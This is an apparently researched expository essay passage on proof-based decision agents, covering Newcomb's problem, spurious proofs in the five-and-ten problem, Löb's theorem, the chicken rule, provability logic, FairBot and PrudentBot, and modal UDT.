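| 30 | 1.4 × 10^36 | 45 billion years |
| 89 | 1.6 × 10^107 | 5 × 10^81 years |
| 200 | 7 × 10^240 | 2 × 10^215 years |

A search running for the age of the universe, about 13.8 billion years, would finish checking the candidate proofs of length 29 and about a quarter of those of length 30.

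The theorem alone is longer than that, and a proof has to end with the theorem. Slepnev's version, "agent()==1 implies world()==1000000", has 35 characters. One-letter names and an arrow for "implies" shorten it to 17, but none of the 16 symbols means "the agent program", so the formula has to include a full definition of the program in PA. A proof of 200 symbols would be remarkably short for bare PA, since the numeral for a million already takes 160. Yet there are about 10^241 strings of up to 200 symbols, 10^205 times as many as the computer could have checked since the universe began.

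A better enumerator could reach longer proofs. In Discher's pruned lists for propositional logic, the number of candidates tripled with every two additional symbols. At that rate, and if pruning took no computing time, the same computer would reach a length of about 150 symbols. That would be enough for the seven-line proof if PA could express it in 89 symbols, but far too few for a proof with thousands.

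These times are for reaching the intended proof, but Slepnev's agent has to keep searching after it finds that proof. Critch and colleagues study programs that each look for a proof of one particular sentence and act as soon as they find one. They call their alphabetical search "terribly inefficient", but point out that it would finish in a fraction of a second if the right proof happened to come first. That order wouldn't make Slepnev's agent any faster, because it has to finish its list before it can choose.

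Its running time therefore depends on L, not on the length of the proofs it uses. Slepnev wanted one agent program that would do well in many worlds, so the programmer has to choose L without knowing in advance what world() looks like, and will probably set it well above what Newcomb's problem needs. If the intended proofs have 200 symbols and L is 250, finishing the search takes about 10^60 times as long as reaching those proofs.

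Running the world program doubles the work, because world() calls agent() twice and each call repeats the whole search. Each extra symbol in L multiplies the work by 16, so the second call adds only about as much work as raising L by a quarter of a symbol. An implementation could also store the first answer and reuse it.

Duclaux and colleagues likewise describe the bounded searches in their own framework as finite but "computationally impractical". They establish what their programs do by proving theorems about them, without running the searches.

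### Two runs instead of a search

Substitution solves the same problem with two runs of a small program, which together take a few millionths of a second. The program returns 1,000,000 when both calls to agent() are replaced with 1, and 1,000 when both are replaced with 2.

Each run also gives us a proof. A record of the run with 1 in place of agent() contains the facts in lines 4 to 6 of the seven-line proof. Adding the assumption at the start and the implication at the end gives the intended proof. Duclaux and colleagues point out more generally that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. The intended proof is therefore easy to construct from the program's text. The enumeration is slow because it doesn't use that text and goes through the same strings in the same order for every world program.

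A theorem prover that takes larger steps would also find the proof quickly. With rules such as "replace agent() with its assumed value" and "resolve an *if* whose test has a known answer", the proof takes about five steps. If there are 50 possible moves at each step, there are about 310 million sequences of five moves, and an ordinary computer could try them all. Actual provers are faster because they try promising moves first.

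Exhaustive search is still infeasible with larger steps. If the limit is 20 steps, to allow for harder worlds, there are about 10^34 sequences to check, which would take the imaginary computer about 300 million years.

### When the predictor runs a different program

Substitution works only if the agent knows where its own output enters the world program. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can find those places by searching the program's text for "agent()". In Nesov's variant, the same search would miss the predictor's call to agent2(), and the agent would take both boxes.

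The test runs may also never finish. If agent2() is a rewritten copy of an agent that works by substitution, each test run starts more test runs, causing the infinite regress that Slepnev's agent avoids. Duclaux and colleagues cite this risk as their reason for focusing on programs that use proofs.

Nesov described a more extreme case in the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The world program calls agent1() and agent2(), while the agent knows its own code as agent3(). Because the world program doesn't mention agent3(), there is nothing to substitute. An agent that searches for proofs can still make the right choice if it proves that agent1() and agent2() return the same value as agent3(). The seven-line proof then works with two extra lines.

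If a person points out the copies, the agent can substitute there as well, but finding them is difficult. Comparing texts catches exact copies. CliqueBot, a program from open-source game theory, does this and cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Renaming one variable defeats the test. A comparison that ignores names and spacing would catch some more copies, but not a program that does the same work in a different order.

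Suppose, for example, that agent2() checks the same candidate proofs as agent() but in reverse order. It ends up with the same list of actions and utilities, so barring ties it picks the same action. A person can see this without running either program. A proof in PA has to use the same general argument, because a record of either program's run would be far longer than L. That argument might be quite short for a formal proof. If the two programs instead reached the same answer for unrelated reasons, there might be no proof much shorter than a record of their runs.

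No method can always tell whether a program is a copy. Take any program P that has no input, and let Q be a program that runs P and then returns 1. Q returns the same value as the one-line program "return 1" exactly when P halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide for every P whether it halts, so no program can decide for every Q whether it matches "return 1".

If we know that both programs halt, we can settle the question by running them, although this can take arbitrarily long. This method fails for agents that take an input, as in Wei Dai's version of updateless decision theory. Let R be a program that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. R always halts, and it matches the one-line program "return 0" on every input exactly when P runs forever. No program can decide in general whether P runs forever.

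Proof search has the same restriction. An agent with limit L recognizes a copy only if the proof of equality and the rest of the argument fit within L symbols. If it misses the predictor's copy, it usually finds no proof connecting its action to the contents of the opaque box. It then finds no counterfactual utility statement for either action and falls back on its default.

The comment was right about the algorithm as Slepnev wrote it, and a faster computer wouldn't change that. But two short runs solve the version of Newcomb's problem that Slepnev programmed, so the algorithm's infeasibility doesn't show that the problem is hard. Nesov's variants do need a proof, but only that agent2() and agent() return the same number. Once an agent has proved this, it can substitute its action for both calls and run the program.

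## Why the search cannot simply be stopped early

The argument that Slepnev's agent chooses well relies on a complete list of proofs up to length L. An agent that searches for proofs could avoid most of the work by stopping once it has one counterfactual utility statement for each action, or by trying the most promising proofs first. Every proof it used would still be valid, but with only a partial list, a valid proof can lead it to the worse action.

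### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 5:
        return 5
    return 10
```

PA has short intended proofs that taking the $5 pays 5 and that taking the $10 pays 10. But suppose an agent stops searching once it has proved one statement about each action, and the first one it proves about the $10 is "agent() = 10 implies world() = 0". It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. The premise "agent() = 10" is then false, which makes the statement true. The agent has made no logical error, and nothing that happens later will contradict its reasoning.

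This is another spurious proof, but this one is self-fulfilling. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains that the agent takes the $5 because it can prove that the $10 would be worth little, and that it can prove this only because it takes the $5.

This shows only that the mistake would be consistent with itself. The statement about the $10 becomes true because of the agent's choice, so it isn't obvious how the agent could prove it before choosing. The explanation comes from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955.

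### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "if S is provable, then S", then PA proves S. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that the condition concerns what PA can prove about itself, not what we believe about it. Most of us believe "if PA proves S, then S" for every sentence S, but PA can prove this only for the sentences it already proves.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "if S is provable, then S", and add "not S" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that S has no proof in PA. But S has no proof in PA exactly when adding "not S" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. So "not S" contradicts PA, which means that PA proves S.

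If PA can prove that a proof of some sentence would make the sentence true, then PA can prove the sentence itself. "The agent takes the $5" might be such a sentence, because a proof of it could lead the agent to take the $5.

### The argument line by line

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out the reasoning for an agent that stops early. In slightly expanded form, it goes like this:

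1. PA proves "agent() = 5 implies world() = 5". This is the intended proof.
2. PA proves that line 1 has a proof, since it can verify any proof that exists.
3. PA proves that the agent finds this proof. *(Needs the search order.)*
4. Now suppose that "agent() = 5" is provable.
5. Then "agent() is not 10" is provable, because the agent returns only one number.
6. Then "agent() = 10 implies world() = 0" is provable, because its premise is provably false.
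7. Then the agent finds that proof, and finds it before a proof of any other utility for the $10. *(Needs the search order.)*
8. Then the agent compares 5 with 0 and returns 5.
9. PA can carry out lines 4 to 8 itself, so it proves "if 'agent() = 5' is provable, then agent() = 5". By Löb's theorem, it proves "agent() = 5".

If PA proves only truths, the agent really does take the $5.

Lines 3 and 7 can't hold for every agent. If they did, the same argument with the two bills swapped would prove "agent() = 10", and PA would be inconsistent. The step from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it" requires PA to prove facts about the order in which the agent searches. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous.

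An agent that lists proofs strictly in order of length, shortest first, would probably find the intended proof before the spurious one in this example. The intended proof about the $10 follows three lines of code, while the spurious one has to describe the agent's search and then apply Löb's theorem. Nobody knows how much length the theorem adds. Levine lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of S might need, given a k-symbol proof of "if S is provable, then S".

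Line 7 may also need a long proof, because it is the claim that part of a search finds nothing. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof that a search fails must sometimes be longer than any proof the search covers. Their example is AntiBot, a program that searches the proofs of at most k symbols for one showing that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Finding one would make the proved sentence false, so the search must fail and AntiBot defects. But any proof that AntiBot defects must be longer than k symbols, or AntiBot would have found it.

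These obstacles make spurious proofs harder to reach, but they don't guarantee that the search will find the intended proofs first. In a world with disguised copies of the agent, the intended proofs may also be long.

### Finishing the list

The 2010 agent avoids the problem by going through all proofs up to length L. As in Newcomb's problem, it chooses correctly if L is large enough to include the intended proof for the best action, even if the list also contains spurious proofs. Here the intended proof shows that taking the $10 pays 10.

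It is hard to choose the length limit L. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, called it a "magic constant" that one can't derive from the world program alone. *A simple approach to 5-and-10* (2018) proposed that the agent collect every provable description of how the world depends on its action and give each action the highest utility found for it. A reply said that the problem returns if the search stops at the first description, and that "nobody knows" whether it returns if the search stops at a maximum length. That is too pessimistic for the five-and-ten problem, where any limit that admits the intended proof about the $10 works.

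Stopping early also makes an agent harder for others to predict. In the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Nesov suggested that a player in the prisoner's dilemma could cooperate as soon as it proved that cooperating pays more than defecting. Slepnev first objected that the other player would then have to prove which proof this player reaches first, not just that the proof exists. He later accepted that the rule would probably work, because only one kind of proof can end the search. But he noted that the rule isn't utility maximization, because a proof that defecting pays more would not make the player defect.

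### Short proofs can be the wrong ones

The intended proof is not necessarily the shortest. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed calling a statement spurious if its shortest proof works by showing that its premise is false. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behavior would then depend on the exact order in which the agent lists proofs, and nobody knew how to discuss that formally.

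*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where the short proof is the misleading one. Action 2 is worth 5. Action 1 is worth 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent looks for a proof of at most n symbols that action 1 is worth 10. It takes action 1 if it finds one and action 2 otherwise.

Assuming that PA is consistent, we would naturally say that action 1 would have paid 10. But every proof of this is longer than n symbols, while PA has a proof that action 1 pays 0 whose length grows only as the logarithm of n. The short proof starts by supposing S, the statement that the agent takes action 1 and is not paid 0. If S is true, then PA is consistent and the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 pays 10. PA also proves that the search succeeded, and therefore that the agent takes action 1. So PA proves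 S, and since PA is consistent, PA + S is consistent too. PA + S therefore proves its own consistency, which makes it inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It follows that PA proves S is false, and so proves that action 1 pays 0.

Each step is valid, but the argument reasons from effect to cause, from the action back to the success of the search that produced it. When we ask what an action would lead to, we usually want to reason only from cause to effect. The example is somewhat artificial because no ordinary program can test whether PA is consistent, but it still shows that a search favoring short proofs may not find the intended one.

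### Playing chicken with the universe

Spurious proofs often depend on the agent being able to prove that it won't take some action. Nesov's remedy, which he worked out in 2011, is to make such proofs impossible by threatening to prove them wrong. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has a provability oracle for a formal system S and follows three steps:

1. If S proves "agent() is not a" for some action a, return a at once.
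2. For every action a, find a utility u such that S proves "agent() = a implies world() = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility from step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. Two lemmas show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

The first lemma is that S proves the two intended statements, as PA did for the 2010 agent.

The second lemma is that S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose S proved that taking one box pays 42. S also proves that taking one box pays 1,000,000, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take one box. (If S also ruled out taking both boxes and the agent checked that first, the agent would take both.) Either way, S would have proved something false, which can't happen if S is sound, meaning that it proves only truths.

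The agent can stop at the first utility it finds for each action, because there is only one to find. If S is sound, the chicken rule never takes effect.

Slepnev first wrote that a violation would make S inconsistent, then corrected this to "unsound" after a comment. To reach a contradiction, S would also have to prove that the agent takes one box. If the agent checks two-boxing first, that would require proving that no proof in S rules out two-boxing. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that some statement has no proof in S amounts to proving that S is consistent, which S can't do. The 2010 agent needs only consistency because its run is finite and PA can represent it in full.

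The oracle agent is optimal in a clear sense, since it takes whichever action S proves is best. But the oracle can't exist as an ordinary program, and the agent gives up if even one action has no provable utility. Benson-Tilsen also finds it unsatisfying that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It's unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule.

### The order of the questions

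Benson-Tilsen then worked out exactly when an agent that stops early goes wrong, assuming that the list of actions is finite, that the world's payoff depends only on the action, that the agent has a provability oracle, and that PA proves the true utility of every action.

For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible utilities, asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action yields each one, and keeps the first that gets a "yes". It then takes the action with the highest kept utility, breaking ties in favor of the action listed later.

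For each action, the agent keeps either the true utility or the first one it asked about. The true utility always gets a "yes". If an earlier utility also gets a "yes", PA proves two different payoffs for the same action, so it also proves that the agent won't take that action. Every utility then gets a "yes", including the first one.

With two actions and no ties, the theorem gives a simple test. The agent takes the worse action exactly when the first utility it asks about for the better action is lower than both of these:

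- the true utility of the worse action
- the first utility it asks about for the worse action

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent asks about 0 first for the $10 and about 5 first for the $5. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent would keep 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it would take the $5. Such a proof would make its own conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem it exists. If the agent asks about 10 first for the $10, the argument fails and the agent takes the $10. For longer lists of actions, the theorem uses a similar comparison for every pair and shows that exactly one action remains, which the agent takes.

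A corollary is that the safe orders begin every list with the highest possible utility, or with infinity, which no action yields. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. PA can prove that an action yields infinity only if it proves that the agent won't take that action. If it did prove this, the agent would assign infinity to the action and take it, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

Benson-Tilsen describes this as the only search strategy that guarantees the best result when the agent knows just the possible actions and utilities. (The proof actually needs two possible utilities above the lowest opening question, so it leaves room for a few exceptions near the top of the list. With only two possible payoffs, for instance, some other orders are also safe.)

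The 2015 procedure in Soares and Fallenstein works on itself without a chicken rule because it tests every action against the best outcome before it considers anything worse. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, that action would pass the test in the first round. The procedure would then have to return either that action, which would contradict the proof, or another action that passes and actually leads to the best outcome.

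Without an oracle, the safe order takes a lot of computation. An agent that starts with utilities that are too high has to rule out a proof for each one before moving down, and an ordinary program with a length limit can do that only by checking every proof up to the limit.

### Chicken without an oracle

In 2012 Slepnev proposed an agent that needs neither an oracle nor a fixed limit:

1. Search until there is at least one counterfactual utility statement for each action. Let L be the length of the longest proof found.
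2. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for one that shows "agent() is not a", for any action a. If there is one, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest utility from step 1.

Suppose that in step 1 this agent finds a spurious proof that the $10 pays 0. A proof has to include its theorem, which mentions the world program, so L is probably larger than the length of that program. The second search is then long enough to include the intended proof that the $10 pays 10. Together, the two proofs show that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent finds this combined proof and takes the $10, so PA has proved a false statement about a finite computation. Therefore, if PA is consistent, step 1 finds only intended proofs.

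The agent chooses its own limit, but the second search is far larger than the first. If L is 200 and the formal system has 16 symbols, the first search covers about 10^241 strings. The second covers strings of up to 10^200 symbols, and the number of such strings has about 1.2 × 10^200 digits. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, too few to write down even one of the longest candidates. Even if step 1 ended at L = 2, which is too short for a proof of anything useful, step 2 would still have about 10^119 strings to check.

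A commenter doubted that the limit needed to grow so fast and suggested L + 1. The second search would then cover only proofs of up to L symbols, which the first search has already checked, so the agent could do both in one pass. This stops any spurious proof that first shows "agent() is not a" and then uses the false premise, because the first part of such a proof is itself a shorter proof of "agent() is not a".

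Nesov replied that an action might have two proofs of almost the same length, say L and L + 10, that give it different utilities. It would then be hard to say why the shorter proof deserves more trust. With a search limit of 10^L, any conflicting proof must be vastly longer than the first, because otherwise the agent would combine the two and act on the contradiction. A limit slightly above 2L is enough to detect a conflicting proof of about the same length, but even that roughly squares the number of candidate proofs.

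Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, and said that the fast growth was mostly for "psychological reassurance" and to make the agent easier to prove things about. Another commenter asked for an example of a spurious proof that doesn't first show "agent() is not a". In the world that tests PA's consistency, there is a short proof that action 1 yields 0, and it never establishes that the agent avoids action 1. Any proof that does establish this is long.

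*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) independently proposes a version of the design that needs less computation. For each action, its agent goes through the proofs one length at a time, looking for either a proof of the action's utility or a proof that it won't take the action. If it finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes the action immediately. Any proof that the agent avoids an action must therefore be longer than the utility proof the agent relies on. The post suggests widening this margin by extending the search for proofs of avoidance by, say, 100 symbols. With an alphabet of 16 symbols, that would multiply the work by about 10^120.

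None of these agents is fast. Slepnev noted that even the 10^L version fails when the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the intended one, though he had no example at the time.

### A valid proof from outside

A practical agent would probably get its proofs from a separate program that searches the most promising places first. Checking a proof takes little computation, but Slepnev (2012) shows in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that passing the check doesn't make it safe to accept a proof from just any source.

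The agent in this example receives a proof as its input. If the proof is valid and shows that some action a pays u and that any other action pays at most u, the agent returns a. Otherwise it solves the problem in its own way. The proof can't contain a statement about an agent that has that same proof as its input, because it would have to be longer than itself. So Slepnev has a program Q produce the proof, and the statement refers to Q instead:

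```
def world():
    if agent(Q()) == 5:
        return 5
    return 10
```

Let X be the sentence "if agent(Q()) = 5, then world() = 5; and if agent(Q()) is not 5, then world() is at most 5." The program Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns that proof.

Suppose that X is provable. Then Q finds a proof, the agent checks it and returns 5, and the world pays 5. This makes the first half of X true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, X is provable. So Q finds a valid proof that nothing pays more than $5, and the agent checks it and takes the $5.

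This argument doesn't need the assumptions about search order in lines 3 and 7 of Benson-Tilsen's argument, because Q searches only for a proof of X and is certain to return one if one exists.

Such a program can arise by accident. Slepnev considers a world that performs a long, complicated computation before it pays the $10. The intended proof about the $10 has to work through that computation, so it becomes much longer, while the spurious proof in favor of the $5 doesn't depend on it and stays about the same length. A proof searcher that starts with the actions likely to have shorter proofs, which seems a sensible way to save time, may therefore find the spurious proof first.

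If the long computation pays $0 instead of $10, the same searcher may choose the $5 for the same spurious reason, and the $5 is then the right choice. So testing an agent on problems with known answers won't necessarily reveal the fault.

### What a proof searcher must guarantee

Suppose an agent collects whatever valid proofs a heuristic searcher supplies and takes the action with the highest proved utility. Like the 2010 agent, it receives exactly the utility it expected. It can get less than the best available utility only if the proofs it collected don't include the intended proof for the best action. The searcher therefore doesn't need to filter out spurious proofs and can skip nearly all candidates, but it must supply that one proof before the agent stops.

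To justify stopping early, the claim that the chosen action is best has to follow from the world program with agent() treated as an unknown value. A proof of the claim alone isn't enough, since X includes such a claim. In the five-and-ten problem, the program can return only 5 or 10, whatever the agent does, so an agent that has proved that taking the $10 pays 10 can safely stop.

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested a related test after noticing that the intended proofs in Newcomb's problem use nothing about the agent's code. Such a proof also works for an agent that does take the action, so it can't rely on the agent avoiding that action. In worlds where every call to the agent is visible, a searcher that uses only these proofs is safe and can build them quickly by substitution.

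The test is too strict for worlds with hidden copies. Recognizing agent2() as a copy usually means examining the agent's own code, but a searcher that may use that code as a premise may also find Löb's argument. The searcher would have to use the code to recognize copies but not to work out which action the agent will reject. The chicken rule achieves this with an oracle. The versions without one either leave some spurious proofs possible or require a longer search than the one they were meant to cut short.

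## Calculating what an unlimited search would find

The 2015 procedure in Soares and Fallenstein needs a provability oracle, which no ordinary program can replace for every sentence of PA. But a short calculation gives the same answers as the oracle for sentences about agents and worlds that depend on each other only through their outputs and what PA can prove about those outputs. A person can use it to work out by hand what an unlimited search would find, without writing out any proofs.

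### A logic of provability

Provability logic, or GL (after Gödel and Löb), is propositional logic with one extra symbol, □, read as "box". The formula □A means that PA proves A. With ¬ for "not" and ⊥ for a contradiction, □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. Löb's theorem becomes □(□A → A) → □A.

Formulas in GL can also refer to themselves. Gödel's famous sentence, which states that it has no proof, is the solution of p ↔ ¬□p, where ↔ means "exactly when". An equation for p has a solution whenever every p on its right-hand side is inside a box, and all its solutions are provably equivalent. Sevilla Molina (2016), in *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, explains how to find the solution by computing truth values one level at a time, starting from level 0:

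1. □A is true at a level if A is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed formula is true there.
2. "Not", "and", "or" and "implies" work as usual within a level.
3. A letter with an equation takes the value of the equation's right-hand side.

The values eventually stop changing. If PA is sound, the settled value is the sentence's actual truth value. PA proves the sentence only if it is true at *every* level.

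Gödel's sentence p is equivalent to ¬□p. At level 0, □p is true, so p is false. At level 1, □p is false because p was false at level 0, so p is true, and it stays true at every higher level. The sentence is therefore true, but PA doesn't prove it.

Each level describes an imaginary situation. At level 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves that it isn't, and the higher levels continue in the same way. PA can't rule out any of these situations, so whatever it proves has to hold in all of them.

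The values settle because a boxed formula can change only once, from true to false. Once the formula inside the box is false at one level, the boxed formula is false at every higher level. If no boxed formula changes between one level and the next, nothing changes after that. So a set of equations with ten different boxed formulas settles by level 10 at the latest.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses GL to study programs that read each other's source code and then play the prisoner's dilemma once. A *modal agent* in the paper cooperates exactly when a certain GL formula is true. The formula may mention how the opponent acts toward the agent and toward simpler modal agents, but only inside boxes, so the agent responds only to what is provable about its opponent.

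FairBot, the simplest interesting example, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, although most people expect both proof searches to fail because each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, p ↔ □p. At level 0, □p is true, so p is true. At each later level, p is true at every lower level, so □p is true and p is true again. p is therefore true at every level, and PA proves it. Slepnev found this result first, using Löb's theorem.

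The two programs don't need to be identical. If p and q stand for the choices of two differently written FairBots, the equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p, and p and q are again true at every level. Barasz and colleagues point out that this works across programming languages and, within limits, even when the two programs search for proofs in different formal systems. CliqueBot, which compares source code, would defect in all these cases.

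FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although defecting would earn FairBot 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot fixes this with a second test. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+n proves whatever is true at every level from n up.

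| Match | Equation for the first player | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | p ↔ □p | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | p ↔ □⊥ | cooperate | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | p ↔ □q, with q ↔ □p | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | p ↔ □□⊥ | cooperate | cooperate | defect |

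The second row shows why PrudentBot needs the stronger system. FairBot defects against DefectBot, but not at level 0, so PA can't prove that it defects, but PA+1 can. If both tests used PA, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against itself. As defined, it cooperates with both, exploits CooperateBot, and can't be exploited if PA is sound.

The reference to a third program is also necessary. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent can't provably cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if its formula mentions only how the opponent treats the agent. Once PA proves that both opponents cooperate with the agent, the boxed parts of the formula have the same truth value for both.

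No agent, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates with you only if PA proves that you cooperate with DefectBot, so it punishes the caution that protects PrudentBot from other opponents. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker standard of optimality among modal agents and left the question open. They said their theorems show that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

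### The cost of the calculation

The outcome of a match between two modal agents depends only on their formulas. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that computes the outcome from these formulas, and they used it to check the paper's theorems.

A sentence with s symbols has at most s boxes and about s parts, so its table has at most s + 1 levels and roughly s² truth values. For 100 symbols, that is about 10,000 values, which an ordinary computer can calculate almost instantly.

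This speed depends on having no variables, which are letters that stand for unknown facts. Pakhomov (2013) states in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* that deciding whether GL proves a formula takes polynomial time if the formula has no variables, but is PSPACE-complete in general, even with only one variable. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes all of NP, so a fast general method for GL would also solve satisfiability quickly. The letters in a match between modal agents don't cause this slowdown because an equation fixes the value of each one.

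Most modal logics don't get easier in this way. *Complexity of the variable-free fragments of non-normal modal logics* (2025) contrasts GL with a family of logics, starting from the basic modal logic K, in which deciding even formulas without variables is PSPACE-hard. GL's table is short because one line of levels is enough for a formula without variables, whereas in K the possible situations can branch.

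### Newcomb's problem in GL

The same method works for an agent in a world program. Slepnev proposed writing updateless decision theory (UDT) in GL. The result, *modal UDT*, is Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 procedure with each question about provability written as a box. It still tries outcomes from best to worst and takes a default action if every test fails.

Let a mean "the agent takes one box". Newcomb's problem has four conceivable payoffs: 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. In Slepnev's world program both calls to the agent return the same number, so the first and last never occur. Modal UDT therefore asks:

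1. Does PA prove that one-boxing pays 1,001,000? Nothing pays that much, so this amounts to □¬a. If so, take one box.
2. Does PA prove that two-boxing pays 1,001,000? This amounts to □a. If so, take both boxes.
3. Does PA prove that one-boxing pays 1,000,000? It does, so take one box.

The agent takes one box if the first test succeeds or the second fails, which gives the equation a ↔ (□¬a or ¬□a).

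| Level | □¬a | □a | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | one box |
| 1 | false | true | two boxes |
| 2 and up | false | false | one box |

So modal UDT takes one box and gets the million. The first two questions act as a chicken rule, which is why the action changes at level 1. Because of that change, PA can't prove that the agent takes one box, but PA+2 can.

### Fair worlds and evil problems

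A world is *fair* if GL proves that the outcome depends only on the agent's action, not on how the agent arrived at it. The main positive result about modal UDT is that for every fair world describable in GL, there is a number n such that modal UDT searching in PA+n gets the best outcome any agent could get there.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives an argument for a closely related claim. Suppose a rival decision theory takes some action in a fair world and gets some outcome, and modal UDT's proof system can prove both facts. Then the system can prove that the same action would give modal UDT the same outcome. Since modal UDT tries better outcomes first, it either reaches this test and takes the action, or has already stopped at a test for an outcome at least as good. If the proof system is sound, modal UDT gets the outcome it proved. A comment under the post adds that a strong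 enough consistency axiom always lets the system prove the two facts, because the truth values settle after finitely many levels.

Sometimes PA alone isn't enough. In a world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't, PA can't prove that either action earns the reward. If you fill in the table, you find that modal UDT takes action 2, which is the wrong one. With PA+1, modal UDT proves that action 1 earns the reward, so it takes action 1.

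No single n works for all fair worlds. For any decision theory, one can build an "evil" problem, a world that computes the action that theory would take in it. An agent that takes this action gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that takes any other action gets the best. The world is fair because the outcome depends only on the action, but an agent following the targeted theory always gets the second-best outcome.

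With two actions, the evil problem for PA-based modal UDT leads to the same equation as Newcomb's problem, where the variable a now means "take action 1". The agent therefore takes action 1, and a simple program that always takes action 2 does better. Modal UDT with PA+2 can prove which action the PA version takes, so it takes action 2 and gets the best outcome, but it has an evil problem of its own.

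It isn't clear how much this should count against the theory. If the targeted agent had returned action 2, the world's model of it would have returned action 2 as well, and the agent would still have come second. It loses only in comparison with a different agent. One reply to the original argument was that the winner does better because it has had longer to think or has information that the loser lacks, not because it is wiser.

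### When the predictor searches for proofs

The optimality result covers worlds that run the agent. Worlds that try to prove what the agent will do are different. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. All four payoffs are now conceivable, and the table is longer:

| Level | Opaque box | First test to succeed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
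| 0 | full | one-boxing pays 1,001,000 | one box |
| 1 | full | two-boxing pays 1,001,000 | two boxes |
| 2 | empty | two-boxing pays 1,001,000 | two boxes |
| 3 | empty | one-boxing pays 1,000,000 | one box |
| 4 and up | empty | none | default |

Modal UDT takes its default action. The box is empty either way, so the agent gets 1,000 if the default is to take both boxes and nothing if the default is to take one. A program that always takes one box gets the million. Because the agent will act against a proof about itself, it takes both boxes at level 1, and after that PA can't prove that it takes one.

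This case was also a good test of the method. Two researchers had worked out an answer on a whiteboard before they extended the evaluator to modal UDT, which took about half a dozen lines of Haskell. The program gave a different answer, and they found a mistake in their proof.

A stronger proof system doesn't remove the problem. Consider two worlds, one that rewards the agent if PA proves it takes action 1 and another that rewards it if PA proves it takes action 2. For each world, there is a program that gets the reward by always taking the right action, but no modal decision theory gets the reward in both. At level 0 every statement that something is provable counts as true, so the theory takes the same action there in both worlds. PA can prove that the theory takes an action only if the theory takes it at every level, so the theory can provably take action 1 in the first world or action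 2 in the second, but not both. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a version that moves to a stronger system each time a search fails, and finds that a constant program can still outperform it when a proof system makes the predictions.

### Searches with a length limit

All of this describes agents with a provability oracle, but an ordinary program has to stop searching at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that the argument for FairBot's cooperation still holds when the search is limited, provided that the limit is large enough.

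Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a proof length that a program can compute from k. Critch's theorem says that if a formal system proves

"for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)",

then there is some threshold such that the system also proves p(k) for every k above it.

The formal system must allow abbreviations within proofs and a way to write the number k in about log k characters, so the bare version of PA doesn't qualify. Suppose that whenever a sentence has an n-character proof, E(n) characters are enough to prove that it has one. Then f(k) must also grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in systems designed to make proofs easy to check, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than every multiple of log k.

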